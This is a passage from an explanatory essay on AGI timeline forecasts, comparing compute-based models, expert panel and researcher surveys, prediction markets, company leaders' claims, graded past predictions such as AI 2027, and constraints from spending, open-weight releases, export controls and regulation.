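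If Lifland's 2030 milestone was three and a half years away at the old pace of progress, doubling that pace once would put it 21 months away, in August 2028. For it to arrive in 2027, progress would have to keep accelerating, or less progress would have to be necessary than he had thought. METR's study makes further acceleration more plausible, but it measures what has already happened. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which seems more reasonable than expecting one that year because of a single heavily redacted study.

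### A compute-based model with later dates

Tom Davidson's version of Cotra's biological anchors model gives a median of 2030 for AGI even with corrected growth rates, which is later than Kokotajlo's median. Both Davidson's version and the AI Futures Model account for AI's help with research, so most of the difference comes from how much effective compute each model requires for AGI.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, by October 2027, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, it will be about 15 times its August 2026 level, or somewhat more if AI speeds up growth. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which is based on the brain, requires about 300,000 times the effective compute used by the best models of 2026.

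| Required growth in effective compute | At 10-fold a year | At 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 14 months | 22 months |
| 300,000-fold | 5.5 years | 8.4 years |

If spending on computation levels off, as the second column of dates assumes, the 15-fold requirement would be met eight months later and the 300,000-fold requirement almost three years later. The more computation AGI needs, the more its timing depends on whether investors keep increasing their spending.

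For coding, the lower requirement is better supported because it is based on what AI models already do in AI companies, not on a comparison with the brain. For AGI, however, the AI Futures Model relies mainly on estimates of research taste to forecast progress from coding to TED-AI, and it assumes that automated researchers will quickly solve any remaining problems. If AI became superb at research but still needed years of experience to run a hospital or manage a team, AGI could arrive later than forecast even if the Automated Coder arrived on schedule.

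## What experts and forecasters expect

In spring 2026, the median expert on a standing panel of more than 300 put AGI at around 2050, if it comes this century. That is more than 20 years later than Kokotajlo's August median of November 2028 for TED-AI. Heads of AI companies and users of the prediction website Metaculus give dates much closer to Kokotajlo's.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its experts include professors of computer science and economics, AI company staff, and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments on world politics, answer the same questions, as do about 1,400 members of the American public.

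In the eighth round, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how likely AGI was to arrive before 2100 and, if it did, in what year. The median expert gave an 80% chance and estimated 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance but estimated 2047.

These years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' estimates reach 50% closer to 2057. These figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately.

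Panellists were also forecasting each other, because the question asks when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, under the strict definition that covers every desk job and limits the running cost. Someone who expects the technology in 2040 but thinks colleagues will need five years to be convinced should answer 2045. An impressive product could also win a majority too early, but that seems less likely, since a sceptic needs only one occupation that AI can't do, and testing them all would take years. So 2050 is probably somewhat later than when the experts expect the technology itself. The institute has planned the panel only through 2028, so a later vote would require extending it.

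The same round repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. Between 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", which the experts already favoured.

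The shift was small given how quickly AI improved over those nine months. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

### The disputed scenario question

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that the experts' forecasts mostly fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

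One piece of evidence for the contrast with company leaders was a figure of 23% for a "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute had asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The original text wrongly described the 23% as the average expert's probability that the world in 2030 would most resemble the rapid scenario, as the blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

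The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of the panel is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute scores answers by squared error, so this expert's best answer is 36%, even though the expert's own probability of rapid progress is 23%. The share won't be near 36% whether or not progress is rapid. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, so nobody can tell what the 23% means.

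The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the format by arguing that a forecast of a vote can be scored later, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. It also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points, but recommended asking experts directly for their own probability and adding a second question for scoring. The eighth round's AGI question is better than the old one because it asks for a probability, but the answers still mix panellists' views of AI with their views of the other panellists.

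Another critic objected that even the "slow" scenario, which included robots that load dishwashers in some homes, was too ambitious for 2030. An overly ambitious slow scenario could have pushed all the answers toward faster progress. On research, though, the scenario has turned out to be too cautious. It described AI systems that rarely produce new solutions to difficult problems, and OpenAI's mathematics papers exceeded that level four years early.

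### The survey of AI researchers

A much larger survey gives a similar date, but its results are three years old. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance, with results from two earlier rounds.

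| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines that can do every occupation is 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions concerned what would be feasible and excluded jobs that inherently need a human, such as serving on a jury.

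Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast for all occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. One possibility is that, just before the question about all occupations, they had people name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having a hard case in mind might have led people to choose a later date. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference seems unlikely to account for 69 years.

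A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. The forecast was 17 years away when researchers named the year in which the chance of AI being able to do every task would reach 50%, but 34 years away when they gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 20 or 50 years ahead. The well-known 2047 estimate combines these two sets of answers, which correspond to about 2040 and about 2057.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the method of combining forecasts also matters. Each researcher gave three pairs, each consisting of a year and a probability. Analysts have to fit a curve to each researcher's pairs and then combine the curves, which Grace and colleagues did by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. If three researchers put the chance by 2045 at 80%, 50% and 5%, the average is 45%, so the combined curve reaches 50%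 later than the middle researcher's curve does.

Researchers also estimated how far their own areas had progressed toward human level since they began working in them. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years to reach human level, or 2042. This is some reason to trust the answer about tasks more than the answer about occupations, though reaching human level in one area is a much smaller achievement than reaching it in all of them.

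Only 15% of the people invited took part. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that this had biased the results and found none that mattered much. Fewer than 8% of participants had thought a lot about when AI would surpass people, which suggests that enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey. Most answers were therefore probably quick guesses by people who know how to improve one kind of algorithm, which is little help in judging how fast the whole field will move.

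Experts' dates have moved less than people often suppose. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that Sandberg and Bostrom polled experts on human-level machine intelligence in 2011 and got a median of 2050. The LEAP experts also chose 2050, though for a differently defined milestone, so the expected wait has shrunk from 39 years to 24 in 15 years.

A newer round of the researcher survey reached over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, according to Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Even these researchers answered a month before DeepSeek released R1. In July 2025, Grace wrote that the results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*.

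### Prediction platforms

On Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast and revise it at any time. In July 2026, the median date for the first "general AI system" was 8 November 2030, on a question posted by a user called Anthony (2020). That was about two and a half years earlier than in late October 2025, when the median was June 2033 and the middle half of the probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045. For a "weakly general" system, which has to meet a lower standard, the July 2026 median was 3 September 2027.

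The question is only a rough substitute for AGI. A single system has to meet four conditions, including a two-hour conversation by text, images and audio in which judges try hard to expose it as a machine. It also needs general robotic skills, which are probably the hardest part, according to *Forecasting AGI*, an essay on prediction markets. An AI system that could do every desk job would fail if it couldn't control a robot well enough, so the 2030 date may largely reflect when forecasters expect robotics to be good enough. But *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that none of the conditions requires long projects or new scientific ideas. A system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

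In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small market in which people bet play money on the same conditions, had an expected date of about 2036. Part of the difference arises because Manifold gives an average, which a few bets on the end of the century can raise by years, while they would hardly affect the Metaculus median.

Forecast dates from these platforms and from well-known individuals tend to follow the news. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone it tracks who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A reversal within months suggests that the evidence only weakly constrains the date. The July figures predate the autumn's mathematics results and METR's study of Anthropic.

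The bigger problem is that people who choose to forecast AI are unusually interested in it, and probably think it more important than most people do. Two groups with excellent forecasting records illustrate how much this could matter. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus conditions. A year later Samotsvety, a team much more interested in AI, gave about 28% by 2030, as 80,000 Hours reports. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and surely explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because 18 years is a large gap and Samotsvety had already been studying AI closely.

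This evidence doesn't show which group was biased. AI attracts believers, but interest in it also leads people to learn about it. The 2022 group made predictions about the growth of training computation that soon proved wrong. Superforecasters earned the name on political questions that resolved within a year or so, and that skill may not carry over to forecasting a new technology decades ahead.

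### What company leaders say

Leaders of AI companies expect AGI soonest. In October 2026, Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala and Exame. In August 2025 he had said five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. On 25 November, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50% and gave a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same month that AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

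Hassabis and Legg seem to disagree about timing as well as definitions. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027 and Legg's earlier estimate of three to six more years still held, full AGI would arrive between late 2030 and late 2033. Hassabis, whose definition of AGI is about as demanding as full AGI, expects it by late 2029.

Leaders of AI companies have reasons to predict that AGI will arrive soon, because early dates help them raise enormous sums and recruit staff who have many other job options. Selection probably biases their forecasts more than these incentives do, even when the forecasts are sincere, because someone who thought AGI was 50 years away would have been unlikely to found a company to build it.

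But company leaders also see models months before anyone else, and their recent forecasts have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. Todd, who scored several groups' forecasts in October 2026, found that the leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast by the same factor would give a date between late 2028 and 2035. This correction is crude, because errors in short forecasts may not apply to long ones, but even 2035 is 15 years before the panel's date.

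### Why surveys give later dates than the models

The AI Futures Model and Davidson's model both give median dates around the end of this decade. The gap between these dates and the expert panel's could come from differences in definitions, knowledge or caution.

Different definitions explain some of the gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and the panel's. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but that substantial disagreement remains even when the definitions are the same. TED-AI sets a higher standard of skill than the panel's definition, but the panel's is stricter about cost and exceptions and requires a majority to agree. If the first suitable system cost 100 times as much as a worker, the cost limit might add about two years.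 Allowing another three years to persuade the panel would move Kokotajlo's forecast from 2028 to 2033, still 17 years earlier than the panel's.

The selection effect also appears when definitions are close. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who had volunteered forecasts the year before gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave 2047 for AI that beats humans at every task, including physical work. They also answered more than a year earlier, so the comparison isn't exact, but neither difference seems likely to explain a 17-year gap.

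Differences in information explain less of the gap between these forecasts than they seem to. The panel answered before METR's study of Anthropic, which helped bring Lifland's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward by about three years, but a similar change would move the panel's date only to 2047. Metaculus users had much the same public evidence in July as the panel had in May, yet their median was almost 20 years earlier, even though their milestone includes robots.

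Inside knowledge doesn't obviously explain the gap either. In the panel's first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave very similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce. But the panel is a poor test of what company leaders know, because only 20 of its industry members worked at any of five leading AI companies.

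There is better evidence that forecasters are cautious, from a question with a fixed definition and public data. In the eighth round of its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on METR's software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. When the survey opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate, so task length had to double about 2.4 times. At METR's doubling time since 2023, that would take until March 2027, and at the slower rate since 2019, until August 2027. The median superforecaster predicted 2028 and the median expert 2030.

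If the experts meant the middle of 2030, they expected each doubling to take about 21 months, compared with four to six and a half months on the trend. At that pace, AI would meet Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder, an 80% horizon of one working year, in 2044. The pace they expected is almost enough on its own to lead to a date like 2050. Some may have doubted that METR would have good enough tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon, but that can't explain a three-year delay.

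The superforecasters' 2028 forecast implies that the time horizon doubles every 11 months, which would bring it to one year in 2035. They still put AGI in 2047, so they must expect something other than software skill to hold it back for another 12 years.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark scores show about progress toward AGI, and more benchmark scores won't settle it. Sarma and colleagues likewise note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

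The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The panel's question didn't include that assumption, so the panel's date of 2050 has to allow for the possibility of a strict licensing law or an international agreement to stop building larger models. The panel could reasonably give that date even if it expected the technology to be achievable much earlier.

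## The assumptions behind the forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Nobody can yet check whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2050, but forecasters have also made many shorter-term predictions about AI, and the dates for some of those have now passed.

### AI 2027 compared with events

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and expresses the results as a pace, where 0.5 means that events moved half as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario has the leading AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, reached that valuation around October, about six months after publication, so its pace was roughly a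 third of the scenario's.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The group put the overall pace at about 65%, averaging across categories of predictions. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing, which grew mostly on schedule. The scenario's broader descriptions did better. For instance, they correctly anticipated that AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents took off.

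The group graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It had dropped some older predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, so the two grades aren't directly comparable. The scenario was right that early 2026 would be about automating coding, and roughly right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group has seen no sign of that. The group's largest error was expecting public attention to AI to rise much more than a survey found.

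If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder will arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it will arrive in early 2028.

One of the weakest predictions in February was how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario has AI speeding it up by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, and METR credits AI with only about 80% of the acceleration, but the prediction no longer looks very late. thezvi interprets METR's study as putting progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

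The forecasters are grading their own predictions, though they publish every item. A more serious limitation is that most of the items so far test whether existing trends continued. The boldest part of the scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, doesn't begin until 2027.

### Panels and tournaments

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

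| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000 tonnes. The real figure was about 10,000 tonnes.

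Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate but still didn't beat the formula. Many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which suits such a formula. The result therefore supports extending a trend for two or three years, but gives little support for extending it for ten.

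People with short timelines have a better record on benchmarks. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 forecasters, half of whom expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%, 80.9%) and too low on Cybench, a set of hacking problems (62%, 82%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

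Forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner. Forecasters can therefore agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions likewise had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks.

The experts on the institute's newer panel also underestimated AI. In the spring 2026 survey, their median forecast was that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Most of the growth the panel expected in 2026 had happened by then.

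The panel's answers also fit together poorly. A rise to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. The same experts expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030. If that means mid-2030, the horizon would double only every 34 months after 2026. These are medians of separate answers, but the contrast suggests that many panellists followed the trend for the near future and then relied on a general feeling that progress would slow.

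Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* that the panel's experts also gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or greatly help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. These problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, are some of the most famous in mathematics. An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this result alone would mean little. Together with the others, it suggests that careful forecasters tend to expect too little of AI in the short term.

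Even people who follow AI closely often make wrong predictions about it. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions, judging 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong.

### Predictions about open models

Forecasters have made opposite mistakes about open-weight models. In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the leading companies made nearly all the important discoveries and had stopped publishing them. He therefore expected "far more divergence" between closed and open models within a couple of years. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, an essay on how such scenarios neglect open models, quotes this prediction.

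*Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) counts this as the only clear error among eight of his major predictions. Three were on track, including those for investment and effective compute, and the other four were not yet due. The author, who drafted the scorecard with Claude's help, estimated that the best open models were three to six months behind.

Aschenbrenner expected closed models' lead over open ones to widen a great deal, but it is still a matter of months. A reader objected that investors must expect the lead to last, since they are still putting enormous sums into closed models. Aschenbrenner could also have meant only that the very best models would stay closed, which they have. The best evidence in his favour is that open models' lag on private benchmarks has grown since early 2025. The scorecard's author would reconsider if open models fell more than 18 months behind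 for two generations in a row.

In *Prediction*, by contrast, Dborin (2026) extended a trend in which the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since summer 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. That date has passed, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind overall.

Dborin didn't take the date seriously either. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, open models' average lag stayed just under five months. On coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown somewhat. A straight line was also a poor choice because it doesn't stop at zero. Extended into 2027, it would imply that open models reach each new level of ability before the best closed models.

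### Money, chips and power

Fast growth in effective compute depends partly on fast growth in spending, and so far AI companies' revenue has risen quickly enough to encourage that spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

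Some of this acceleration comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If they start from their annualised revenues at the end of 2024, $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion, and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined revenue rises 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. The total will therefore keep accelerating only until Anthropic makes up most of it.

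Spending can't grow at its present rate for long. A company that spends $30 billion a year on computing and increases that 2.5-fold annually would be spending $2.9 trillion five years later. The AI Futures Project already allows for some slowing. In February it calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027, or in mid-2028 if computing and research staff also grew more slowly.

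The assumption would fail sooner if investors lost confidence. Anthropic held the largest stock-market flotation in history on 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), but financial markets have been troubled since. A fall in share prices matters most to companies that must raise money for data centres before the centres earn anything.

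The spread of cheap AI could cut the revenue that pays for frontier models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. One technology executive said cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter's rankings exaggerate the shift because most Claude users don't use the marketplace. Frontier companies' revenue has also still grown very fast. But if customers decide that models matching the frontier of six months ago are good enough, the usual assumptions that frontier spending will keep growing and that cheap models will stay close behind can't both hold for long.

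Money also helps only if it can buy chips and electricity. American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. A shortage of chips, a slow power connection or local opposition could delay them even if investors were still willing to fund them.

AI research is also using more of this computing. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 240 working days, that would come to about $580,000, compared with a salary of around $350,000 for a junior research scientist there. The agents cost OpenAI less than the list price to run, but they take up chips that it could use for training or customers.

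### From benchmarks to real work

Forecasts based on METR's time horizons assume that better results on its tasks lead to similar improvements in actual work. But METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. As Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, the AI doesn't have to deal with other agents, and its mistakes rarely have lasting consequences.

OpenAI's records of its own research provide a more realistic test. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks its agents completed without help rose as follows:

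| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The table would understate the agents' improvement if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to choose tasks that suit AI.

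After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, Naam calculates from these data that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. Google's figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

A 33-fold gap need not delay a forecast by much, because it is about five doublings, which take 22 months at METR's rate since 2023. The slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon since June is a stronger reason to expect later dates.

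The table partly supports the other side. OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At these lower success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is roughly METR's long-run pace or faster. On real work, agents therefore seem to be improving quickly at low reliability and slowly at high reliability. Progress at low reliability helps a researcher who can recognise and discard bad results, but a company that wants to replace the researcher needs high reliability.

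The same distinction helps explain a milestone that OpenAI announced in September. The company said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which can do well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's agents were completing barely a third of four- to eight-hour tasks alone. The two results are compatible because the intern works under human direction. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be a much better test of whether AI can do research without that direction.

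The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR has also compared what people and AI agents spend to get the same research result. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that human contributors spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, starting from an entry that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved training speed by about 1% and 1.5%. The best model was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300, because its returns fell as it spent more. Newer models may do better, but the results fit what one would expect if agents are good at small improvements and still poor at long projects.

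AI is useful to the people who have it. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Revenue, which is also evidence of usefulness, grew about twice as fast in 2025 as forecasters expected, while benchmark scores mostly matched their forecasts. Customers seem to have found at least as much use for the models as the scores implied.

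The mathematics results leave the question open. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. In that case, forecasts of an Automated Coder could still hold, since a computer can check much of a programmer's work, but forecasts of AGI could not. If AI keeps improving on checkable tasks while its 80% horizon on ordinary work stays below an hour, the dates based on benchmarks will be much too early.

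### Whether developers keep releasing weights

Forecasts that a home computer will match a given frontier model within a few years assume that somebody will release a suitable open model. Companies' promises are a poor guide to whether they will. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, for a closed one. Meta's next generation of models, known as Avocado, was also expected to be closed, but in April 2026 the company said it planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving toward closed releases.

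Other companies have commercial reasons to release weights. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models because it expects people who customise their own models to buy more chips. Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, debuted in July with an open-weight model. If one company stops releasing weights, others may take its place, though their models may not be as good.

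The more serious risk is that the best open-weight models come from one country. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft rules would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. They would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

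The exemption protects models that people can already download, which no government could recall anyway. It protects future models less, because they would still need a licence, even if a simpler one. If Beijing refused to license the strongest models, the lag would grow by a month every month until a developer elsewhere caught up with the last Chinese release. Small models for home use would probably be affected less at first, because developers could keep distilling and improving the large open models that already exist.

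Some forecasters think open models will hardly matter. The essay that quotes Aschenbrenner criticises *AI 2027* for leaving them out, since abilities the scenario treats as terrifying in early 2028 would be freely available a year later. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that by then the leading developers would have vast numbers of superintelligent systems, which could find and stop most people who misused an older model. His reply holds only if AI improves as fast as in the scenario and someone controls those systems. If AI improves more slowly, a year-old model is still close to the best available, and leaving out open models is a much bigger mistake.

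### Access to frontier outputs

Many followers keep up partly by training on the outputs of stronger models, so estimates of the lag assume that they can keep getting those outputs. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, while distilling DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 billion. Anthropic estimates that new safeguards have cut such collection by 90–99%. A 90% cut from MiniMax's total would leave about 10 billion tokens, more than the R1 distillation needed, but a 99% cut would leave only about 1 billion.

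Governments can cut off access more completely. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. For those 19 days, paying customers couldn't use either model, and rivals couldn't collect new outputs from them. An interruption this short hardly affects a lag of several months, but it showed that the government could stop paid access, the fastest way for advanced AI to spread, almost overnight.

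A longer interruption could come from the companies themselves, if they keep their best models for internal research. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic includes unreleased models, while an estimate published with Claude Haiku 5.5 left out the newest of them and was 1.7-fold, according to Infobae. Rivals can distil only the models they can access, so if the leaders held models back for a year, followers would be learning from models that were already a year old.

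### Government limits on development

The AI Futures Project explicitly bases its dates on the assumption that nobody slows AI down, and most simple extrapolations rest on the same assumption without stating it. So far, governments have mainly interfered with releases. Lawfare describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

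A 30-day wait before release would barely change the date of AGI, because the developer could continue its research during the wait. The wait could also make open models look closer to the frontier. Researchers usually measure the lag from the day a closed model comes out, so delaying that day shortens the measured lag without improving the open model.

Companies have shown some willingness to slow their own work. After an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it improved security, testing and monitoring. It also says it doesn't know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better ones. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace, but METR found that the company's progress was accelerating. A company that slows down alone risks losing its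 lead, so a lasting slowdown would probably require a law or an agreement that also covered its rivals.

An enforceable limit on the size of training runs would depart much further from past trends. If effective compute could grow only through better algorithms, at threefold a year instead of tenfold, a 15-fold increase would take 30 months instead of 14. The 300,000-fold increase that Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires would take more than 11 years instead of five and a half. Actual delays might be shorter, because developers could still spend more on experiments and on running their models for longer.

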